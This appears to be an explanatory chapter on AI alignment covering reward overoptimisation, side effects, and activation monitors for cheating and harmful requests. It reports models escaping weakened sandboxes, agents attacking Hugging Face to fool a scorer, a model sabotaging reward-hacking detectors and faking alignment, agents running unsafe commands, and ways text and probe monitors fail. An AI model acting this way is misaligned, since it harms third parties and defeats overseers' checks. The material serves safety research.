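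Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. Most of the test's 1,800 or more scenarios could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement, but because the model so often suspects it is being tested, it is hard to know how much of the improvement would hold outside a test. Anthropic acknowledges that this suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, and it relies on monitoring during training, reviews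 of internal use, outside testers and interpretability to compensate.

It is less clear how much the internal evidence affects the final decision. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed this to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, where models had misbehaved in ways that people could observe. The estimate was still "low" in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that rating for the newest models but complains that Anthropic's risk ratings are ultimately a matter of "vibes". Anthropic collects a great deal of data and then makes a judgement, without having said beforehand which results would have changed it.

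### The argument that interpretability cannot be relied on

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. He does not expect looking inside a system to provide the near-certainty that behavioural tests cannot. Present methods explain only part of what a network computes, and their explanations contain errors that are hard to measure. Failing to find a deceptive objective therefore proves little, because nobody knows what the methods have missed, although finding one would be strong evidence that it exists.

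The results on *AuditBench* support him. Tools for examining a model's internals often failed to help, even when the model had an implanted fault and the auditor knew there was one. A deceptive model can also mislead auditors, whether they examine its behaviour or its internals.

Nanda still recommends using interpretability as one imperfect layer among several, and he expects no other current approach to be highly reliable for very capable systems either. A tool that catches only some bad models is useful if it catches some that all the other methods would miss.

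How much internal tests add to behavioural tests depends on how far the two miss the same models. Suppose behavioural tests miss 40% of models with a hidden objective and internal tests miss 70%. If the failures are independent, 28% of the models escape both. If the internal tests catch only models that the behavioural tests already catch, 40% still escape. The model that was sceptical of regulation seems closer to the second case, since the black-box tools found it more often than the sparse autoencoder did. But Taylor and colleagues found in 2025 that auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests of ability.

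Suppressing evaluation awareness suggests a different way to combine internal and behavioural methods. The internal method makes the model less likely to recognise a behavioural test. The model's behaviour then provides the evidence, so the internal method doesn't have to find the hidden objective by itself.

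## How strong optimisation of a set objective causes side effects

Auditors look for objectives that developers did not intend, but an intended objective, learned correctly, can also do harm if it leaves out things that people value. For example, a cleaning robot whose only objective is to remove dust has no reason to avoid an earring on the floor. A weak robot might never reach the earring, but a stronger one that cleans every corner probably will. If the stronger robot can also move furniture and order chemicals, it has many more ways to damage other things in exchange for slightly less dust.

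The set objective is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what people want. A side effect is an unwanted change that a system causes while pursuing an objective that doesn't cover it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing an objective to drafting a contract, since both involve turning intentions into terms that can't cover everything.

### Trading away what the objective omits

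*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the mechanism with a simple model. People value several attributes of the world, but the objective they give a robot includes only some of them. Increasing any attribute benefits people, and increasing any included attribute raises the robot's score. Because resources are limited, the robot eventually has to reduce one attribute to increase another. It continues for as long as it can improve its score, and nobody changes the objective along the way.

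Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and limited attention means that their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can fall below zero.

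| Each mentioned attribute | Each omitted attribute | Objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, optimisation helps people because revenue and engagement are scarce. After the second row, further optimisation hurts them. The last step adds only 0.14 to the objective and leaves people 1.86 worse off, but the system takes it anyway because its objective does not include this loss.

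Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a robot settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. In the example, the minimum is zero and the damage is modest. They also prove that people's utility ends up below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the objective includes and whatever algorithm the robot uses.

The second result also requires, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This is usually true if things become more valuable to people as they run out. It would be false if gaining one unit of revenue always reduced well-being by exactly one unit and people valued the two equally, since people could then trade one for the other forever without loss. The theorem also doesn't cover an objective that the robot can satisfy completely,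 such as "earn ten units of revenue", because further revenue wouldn't raise its score.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four forms of it in 2018. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applied these forms to the reward models that developers use to train chatbots.

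In the regressional form, the measure contains random error. Suppose that a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 4 points above average will typically be only 2 points better than average, because the other 2 points come from error. Choosing answers with higher scores still gives better answers, but quality rises by less than the score does.

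The extremal form of Goodhart's law occurs when a measure tracks the intended goal in the usual range but not outside it. For example, a reward model may learn to reward length because longer answers were better throughout its training data. A chatbot that optimises this reward may then write an essay when the user wanted one sentence.

In the causal form, the measure and the quality go together only because they share a cause. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, but padding an answer makes it longer without making it more informative.

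The adversarial form requires the system to manipulate its own measurement. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to fool the program that scored them.

### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues also measured how much optimisation is too much. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been very expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices and used these as proxies.

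The simplest way to optimise against a proxy is best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far this moves the system from the starting model, researchers use the KL divergence. This is the average, over the new system's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the results fit the curve

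true reward = d(α − βd),

where zero is the average reward of the starting model. The constant α sets how fast the answers improve at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's faults eat into the gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve gives:

| d | KL divergence | Answers to choose from | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
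| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

So it is best here to stop at 147 answers. With 24 million, the answer the proxy scores highest would be no better than one picked at random, even though its proxy score would be higher than with 147. Gao and colleagues fitted their curve to data with up to 1,000 answers and correctly predicted results for up to 60,000, so the last row goes well beyond anything they tested.

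*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model has three possible answers to a question. It gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time, and their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that only the third answer has. The scores are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest. Optimisation multiplies each answer's probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

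| Optimisation | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| Moderate (λ = 0.1) | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.82 |
| Strong (λ = 0.02) | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.47 |

Moderate optimisation mostly replaces the second answer with the first, which is an improvement. The third answer is too rare to matter much until optimisation is strong. Someone who checked the proxy on the model's ordinary answers would have thought it fairly reliable, because it ranks the two common ones correctly.

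### Newer measurements

The 2022 measurements used models from the GPT-3 generation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) is the most thorough recent successor. It examines how the highest reachable true reward depends on the number of comparisons the proxy learns from. The gold reward model has 70 billion weights, the proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion, and the experiments selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts.

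It grows very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range tested, increases it by only about 40%. The formula fit very closely when the comparisons were free of errors and slightly less closely when random noise reversed a third of them. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fit the data about as well, but under either formula each further gain requires far more data than the last.

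Aouad and colleagues also prove a ceiling in a simplified model where answers' true rewards follow a bell curve:

gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that would suit a given prompt. If σ is 1, p is 1% and M is 300,000, the logarithm is 8.7, so once K reaches 8.7, further optimisation with that amount of data can't raise the ceiling. The formula doesn't imply that quality will fall after that point.

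*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes work by Khalaf and colleagues in which, as optimisation of a proxy increased, true quality could rise and then fall, improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. The damage depends on whether the proxy's errors favour particular answers. A proxy that scores every answer five points too high does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. By contrast, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

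In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained for legal reasoning seems to have got worse early in training. Between the 15th and 45th steps, its proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, training turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into right ones. The answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. At the 45th step, the recorded KL divergence from the starting model was still below 0.01, so staying close to that model does not guarantee safety.

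Overoptimisation also affects some newer methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Penalising long answers did not remove the effect and may have made it worse.

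### Whether the damage could be catastrophic

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when the mechanism that makes a chatbot apologise too much would lead to disaster. They study objectives that score only outcomes, not how the agent brings them about. In one of their examples, a very capable agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its objective is based on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages happen because safety systems shut part of the grid down, so the agent loosens the safety limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. An incompetent agent would be much safer, since it could hardly get a change to the code accepted.

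Designers could rule out this particular trick once they knew about it, but there may be too many others to list. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a safe objective must contain a minimum amount of information about what people want. That minimum is roughly

(bits needed to identify one safe outcome) ÷ (chance that a capable agent could bring a given outcome about).

Marklund and colleagues divide by the chance that an outcome is attainable because a designer who specifies only one safe outcome may find that it can't be attained. The designer therefore needs a long list of alternatives. If identifying a safe outcome took 1,000 bits and each outcome had a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the objective would need about a billion bits. They think the real figure would be vastly larger.

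The theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other, which is clearly false of human preferences. People can approve a whole class of outcomes, such as all those in which the lights stay on. Marklund and colleagues reply that similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, so grouping them hardly shortens the list. This is plausible for narrow groups but less so for broad ones, because a capable agent could nearly always reach something in a broad group. However, a broad group will also contain outcomes people would hate, such as the lights staying on because somebody has disabled the grid's safety systems. The paper makes a good case that a very large amount of information could be needed, but its conditions are too strong to show that catastrophe is the normal result.

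### Agents that put the task first

People usually give agents their objectives as short instructions, which leave out almost everything else they want. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested what agents do when following an instruction would be unsafe, unreasonable or impossible. They gave agents 90 tasks of three kinds on a simulated desktop computer. Some looked harmless until the agent saw the context, such as copying a text file into a comment when the file contained a death threat. Others were ambiguous, such as running "the script" that tidies a folder when there were two scripts and one deleted everything. The rest were contradictory or impossible, such as protecting confidential files by giving everyone full access.

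Another language model judged whether each agent meant to go ahead regardless, and whether it succeeded. These are the results for five of the nine models:

| Model | Meant to go ahead | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% |
| Computer-Use-Preview | 73.3% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% |
| Average of all nine | 80.8% | 41.3% |

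The small Llama model did the least damage, but only because it was bad at using a computer. If it became more capable without becoming more careful, it would do more harm.

Some failures came from not noticing the problem, but others happened after the agent had noticed it. One agent, based on OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote that giving everyone access to the files was insecure, recommended a safer setting, and then typed the insecure command anyway. Telling agents to consider the context and reflect before each step lowered the first figure from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4, but a lot of unsafe behaviour remained.

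Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably provoked this behaviour, so 80.8% isn't an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use. The models are also at least a year old, and newer ones may do better.

### Reward hacking that spreads

Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on its objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, suggests that reward hacking can affect a model's behaviour well beyond the task. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at programming, then trained it on real programming tasks that they knew were vulnerable to such cheating. One trick was to make a program exit early so that its tests appeared to have passed.

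When the model learned to cheat, it also started to misbehave in ways nobody had trained or instructed it to. It pretended to be aligned and cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

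When the model was told in its training prompts that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the other misconduct largely failed to appear. One interpretation is that cheating teaches a model to break rules in general only when it goes against the model's instructions. The experiment was somewhat artificial, because the researchers supplied the tricks and picked tasks where those tricks would work.

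The most serious known case of agents trying to beat a scorer happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym. Each ExploitGym task requires an agent to exploit a given weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

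METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face primarily to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, and the flags the agents already had would have been enough.

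OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, and describes these actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Some agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside the scope of their task. An agent with an impossible task could pass only by fooling the scorer, and the harm to a third party did not count against it.

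METR inferred the agents' motive mostly from their messages and written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that drove them. Its investigators had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to help analyse them, and these were often unreliable. But the agents under investigation had to agree on their aims to cooperate, which makes their messages better evidence than one model's private explanation would be. A test doesn't normally update a model's weights, so a good score would have brought these agents no reward. They may have learned in training to satisfy whatever scores them, and carried that aim into the test.

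### Penalties for changing too much

Several remedies treat the system as a black box. One is to stop it from changing anything its objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system holds every omitted attribute constant, and its objective reflects how people value the rest, any gain on the objective is a real gain for people. But the system has to know what to hold constant, and the objective was incomplete because nobody could list everything. The restriction can also be too strict. In the recommendation example, diversity and well-being use up nearly all the available attention, so a system that must leave them unchanged can't improve revenue or engagement.

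Attainable utility preservation avoids the need for a complete list. Turner, who later supervised the maze experiments, proposed it with Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). The agent has some auxiliary goals, which can be arbitrary, and pays a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could achieve them. The adjusted reward for taking action a in state s is

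R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

R is the set reward, Qᵢ is the total reward the agent could expect if it switched to auxiliary goal i, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The absolute value bars make the penalty count gains as well as losses, so it also discourages an agent from acquiring power it doesn't need.

Suppose the cleaning robot has two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing. One is to put the earring on the table. Sweeping up the earring reduces that goal's value to zero, so the fraction is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. The route over the earring earns a reward of 5 and the route round it earns 4.8. With λ = 1, the route over the earring is worth 4.5 after the penalty, so the robot goes round. With λ = 0.2, that route is worth 4.9, so the robot sweeps up the earring.

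The method therefore depends on a good choice of λ. If λ is too low, the penalty doesn't prevent the damage, and if it is too high, the robot does nothing. The method also depends on auxiliary goals that happen to involve what people care about. If neither goal had involved the earring, the penalty would have been zero. Random goals may do this surprisingly well. In a follow-up, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used a single randomly generated goal in a game full of fragile patterns, and the agent avoided many side effects while still doing its task.

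Outside a game, an agent would struggle to estimate these values accurately. Doing nothing also isn't always a safe standard of comparison, since a car that does nothing on a motorway will crash. The researcher Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that an agent might build a second agent to do the damage while keeping its own abilities, and so its penalty, almost unchanged. The penalty can also prevent changes that people want, such as curing a disease, because they affect many other things.

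People can also update the objective while the system is running. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates lead to the best possible state if the system also leaves the attributes not mentioned unchanged. Each update should mention the attribute that is currently most worth increasing and the one least worth keeping. In the recommendation example, the first update would mention revenue and diversity, which stand at 1 and 7. The system maximises their sum by bringing both to 5. Doing the same for engagement and well-being brings all four attributes to 5 and true utility to 20, the maximum.

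This requires people to know what they value most at each point, and the robot still has to leave the other attributes alone. If it doesn't, it must change the world slowly compared with how often people check it, and not waste resources. If it might destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately. The robot must also not interfere with the updates.

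### Limits on optimisation

If quality rises before it falls, developers can stop near the peak, often by ending training early or penalising the KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had about the same effect on true reward as stopping early, although they warned that this might depend on their settings. With either method, developers can find the peak only by measuring true quality, which the proxy was meant to make unnecessary. A small sample of human judgements may be enough to do this for a chatbot, but it would be much harder to measure the quality of an agent whose mistakes appear months later.

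Marklund and colleagues prove that an objective can contain arbitrarily little information about people's preferences and still, with the right amount of optimisation, lead to better results than an uninformed agent would achieve. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". The proof doesn't give developers a way to find such an objective or the right amount of optimisation, and the safe amount may be too small to be useful.

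Retraining the reward model on fresh human judgements allows more optimisation before the true reward peaks. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds βd × log k to the true reward. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but that the gains shrink with each round.

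Jessica Taylor proposed a different kind of limit, the quantiliser, in 2016. A quantiliser takes plans from a trusted source, such as a record of what competent people do, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q rather than always taking the highest-scoring one. If q is 1%, no plan can become more than 100 times as likely as it was in the trusted source. So if plans from that source would cause a disaster one time in a million, the quantiliser will cause one at most one time in 10,000, even if its proxy gives disastrous plans the highest scores. Best-of-n selection has a similar guarantee, since it can't make any answer more than n times as likely.

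This guarantee is unusual because it holds whatever the objective leaves out, but it requires a safe source, and a source that is safe for a person may not be safe for a machine that acts on a much larger scale. A quantiliser also can't produce much that its source would almost never produce, such as a design for a drug that no chemist would have thought of. The risk also grows with use. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, a system that makes 10,000 independent decisions has a 63% chance of causing at least one.

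## Using internal evidence to detect and correct unwanted optimisation

Early stopping, quantilisers and penalties for change all limit a system without examining what happens inside it. People with access to the internals can also inspect a reward model before anything optimises against it, watch a system's activations while it runs, or change which internal features it comes to rely on during training. A clearer prompt, cleaner data or a better reward may take less work, so internal evidence is worth using only if it adds something to what those methods achieve.

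### Inspecting what a reward model rewards

A goal may be easier to understand than the behaviour that serves it. A visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport in a strange city can predict where they will end up, but not the turns along the way. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, use this example to argue that people should inspect a learned reward directly before training an agent on it. They believed they were the first to apply interpretability methods for neural networks to reward functions.

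In one experiment, an agent moved through a small grid towards a goal block, which appeared in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 when the agent reached the block and covered it, and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a network to predict this reward from pictures taken before and after each move. They then calculated how much the predicted reward would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker.

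The resulting map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second picture. This was odd, because an agent standing on the block hides it, so only the first picture shows where the block was. The researchers guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, which was to give a reward whenever it saw no goal block. They tested the guess with pictures they made by hand:

| Picture | Correct reward | Learned reward |
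|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | about 1 |
| Two goal blocks, with the agent on one | 1 | about 0 |
| Many goal blocks | 1 | negative |

This is the same mistake as in the cheese maze, but it occurs earlier, in the learned reward rather than in the agent. If the grid contained an object that destroyed goal blocks, the learned reward would encourage the agent to use it.

But the faulty reward taught agents almost as well as the true one, even in a grid that always had two goals. In that grid, the faulty reward gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less for every other move, so reaching a goal was still the best thing to do. The learned reward for the video game Seaquest relied on the score display. Removing the display made the reward much noisier, but an agent trained on the noisy version still performed somewhat comparably. Inspecting the rewards revealed faults but did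 not show whether those faults would affect behaviour.

Learned rewards are hard to interpret partly because very different rewards can favour the same behaviour. Suppose we assign a number to each square of a maze, then add the new square's number minus the old square's to the reward for each move. A route through squares numbered 2, 6, 3 and 7 gains 4 − 3 + 4 = 5. Every other route between the same two squares also gains 7 − 2 = 5, because the numbers in between cancel out. The best route therefore stays the same, although the reward for every move may change. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) remove such differences by converting a learned reward into a simpler equivalent before drawing it. They found that the results were often much easier to understand. Other researchers have built rewards as decision trees, which people can read directly,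 but *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes that this can make the rewards work less well.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the kind of reward model that scores chatbots' text, so that people can break a score down by feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer activates a "correct reasoning" feature at 2 and an "apology" feature at 3, and that the reward model weights them at 0.5 and 0.4. Correct reasoning then adds 1.0 to the score and the apology adds 1.2. A developer who saw this could collect new comparisons in which the better answer doesn't apologise.

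*SAFER* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to choose what to change in the training data, so internal evidence guides data filtering rather than replacing it. It looks for features connected with safety by comparing the answers people chose in a safety dataset with those they rejected. It then tests these features by corrupting or cleaning up targeted parts of the data.

Developers can also test a reward model without looking inside, by giving it two answers that differ only in an apology and comparing the scores. This is simpler and more direct, but someone has to think of testing apologies first. Features are most useful for choosing what to test, just as the pixel map was useful for choosing which pictures to make. Their labels are guesses, so developers still need to run the paired test afterwards.

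A more recent approach looks inside the model being trained, which may form its own expectations of what will score well. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses a model's activations during reinforcement learning to track its assessment of whether a solution is correct, its prediction of whether the solution will earn the proxy reward, and its reasoning about exploits. The model processes the same solutions at every stage of training, including honest ones, cheats and ordinary failures. If it came to predict a reward for solutions that it represented as wrong, developers would have reason to suspect that the reward was faulty and that the model had already detected the fault.

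### Watching a model for cheating

An activation monitor reads a model's activations while the model writes and scores how likely it is to be misbehaving. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built one for three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two copies by their sparse-autoencoder features. They tested it on further copies, whose training data contained 5% to 90% reward hacking, and compared its results with GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers.

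On these copies and the fully hack-trained ones, the monitor's F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. An F1 score combines the share of bad answers a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A monitor that caught 90% of bad answers, with 80% of its alarms correct, would score 0.85. The score doesn't measure how often the monitor flags good answers. The classifier had also learned to recognise how a model was trained, which differs from recognising whether a particular answer cheats.

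The signal was strongest early in the written reasoning in the Llama model, but rose towards the end in the Qwen model. An overseer who checked only the first part of the reasoning would be more likely to miss cheating in Qwen.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled individual attempts instead. They had Qwen3-8B write programs for competition problems, with up to three tries at each, and collected 173,561 attempts. In some problems the model could edit the tests as well as its own code. They counted an attempt as a shortcut if, for example, it tampered with the tests or hard-coded the expected answers, even if this failed. Another language model supplied most of the labels.

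Training detectors on failed shortcuts as well as successful ones made a large difference. On problems with editable tests, detectors trained only on successful cheating often rated shortcut attempts as less suspicious than honest work. Such a detector would be a bad basis for penalising a model during training, because the model could practise cheating until it succeeded.

The table compares detectors by their chance of scoring a randomly chosen shortcut above a randomly chosen honest attempt at the same problem. Random guessing would give 0.5.

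| What the detector uses | Score | Extra time per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B's own opinion, when asked to act as a monitor | 0.785 | 36 ms |
| Simple features of the finished files | 0.985 | 1 ms |
| Activations from writing the code | 0.987 | 3 ms |
| Activations after asking the model whether it was truthful | 0.990–0.993 | 31–33 ms |
| Activations from writing, plus features of the files | 0.997 | 8 ms |

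When Jiang and colleagues allowed 1% false alarms, the combined detector caught 99% of shortcuts, while the detectors that questioned the model about its truthfulness caught 91% to 93%. Activations therefore helped, but features such as whether the tests had changed did nearly as well alone. Activations are also available before the code is finished. The activation detector already scored 0.949 three quarters of the way through the model's final try.

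Changing the prompt had a much larger effect on how often the model cheated. The original prompts told it to pass the tests "by any means necessary", and about 20% of the test attempts were shortcuts. On problems where the tests were read-only, the prompt also said that hard-coding the answers would count as success. Removing this permission cut shortcuts from about 22% of attempts to about 1%. Where asking for honest work can prevent cheating, it makes sense to try that first and use the detector for what remains.

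### Why most alarms can be false

When misbehaviour is rare, most of a monitor's alarms are false, as in the earlier example of a detector for deceitful text. Suppose that 1 run in 1,000 is bad, and that a monitor catches 95% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 are bad, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 good runs, so only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

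If the combined detector's 99% detection and 1% false alarms held everywhere, the meaning of an alarm would still depend heavily on how common cheating was:

| Share of runs that are bad | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 20%, as in the main test | 96% |
| 1%, as with the neutral prompt | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

The last figure is about the same as with 95% detection, because better detection adds only a few real alarms. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the monitor in the first example wrongly flagged 0.1% of good runs instead of 1%, 49% of its alarms would be real.

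A second check can achieve a similar reduction. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that having a comparable language model read everything could double the cost of running a system. A probe instead uses activations that the system has already computed, so developers could run it on everything and send only the flagged runs to the expensive monitor. In the example, the monitor would read 1,094 runs instead of 100,000. If it also caught 95% of bad runs and wrongly flagged 1% of good ones, and the two made independent errors, about 90 real alarms and 10 false ones would remain. Errors are rarely independent, so the real result would be worse, and the monitor would never see the five bad runs that the probe missed.

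A false alarm does little harm when a chatbot only has to rewrite an answer, but one that stops an agent halfway through moving a company's files could leave the files in a worse state than if the agent had finished.

### Detecting harmful requests

Similar monitors look for users with harmful aims. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares a guardrail that companies already use with a classifier that reads activations. In the table, a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training.

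| | Activation classifier | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Plainly harmful requests caught | 64.7% | 97.4% |
| Jailbreaks caught | 59.5% | 28.9% |

The guardrail was far better at the requests it had been specifically trained for, but the activation classifier caught twice as many jailbreaks, so a developer would do better with both than with either alone. Another text classifier in the study caught 99.8% of attacks, but it also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts, which makes it useless in practice.

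Activation monitors can also fail when the inputs change. The Gemini researchers found that probes trained on short texts did not work well on long ones. Similarly, the web agent's probe direction lost much of its effect when the prompt format changed. Developers therefore need to train and test probes on the kinds of input the system will receive in use.

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that monitors which read only text have a more basic weakness. Its researchers trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question, and to deny having this goal. The model kept denying it under aggressive questioning and admitted it only when given a password. In another demonstration, a model hard-coded the answer to a test and explained at length why this was reasonable. A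 weaker model monitoring it accepted the excuse and repeated it almost word for word, although its instructions warned about hard-coded answers.

These examples show how a text monitor can fail, but they don't show that a probe would have succeeded. The word "incidentally" was visible in the answers, so a monitor that compared many answers might have detected it without access to the internals.

### Finding the direction of an unwanted trait

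A monitor responds to misbehaviour one run at a time. Preventing training from teaching the misbehaviour would be better, and researchers have looked for internal directions that could show when training is teaching it.

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language, such as flattery. An automatic procedure produces one group of responses that show the trait and one that do not. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations:

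v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it).

Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) in flattering responses and (1, 1) in plain ones. The flattery vector, which is the difference between these averages, would be (2, 0). If fine-tuning moved the model's typical activations from (1, 1) to (2, 1), they would be halfway towards the flattering average, and a developer could see this before reading any answers. Subtracting half the vector while the model runs would move the activations back to (1, 1). This suppresses the trait without retraining, but the weights still produce the shift, so the developer has to keep subtracting. The subtraction may also remove anything else that differed between the two groups of responses.

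In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause of emergent misalignment, in which one narrow kind of bad conduct spreads to others, as it did in Anthropic's model that learned to cheat at programming. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers about car maintenance. When a user then asked the model for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

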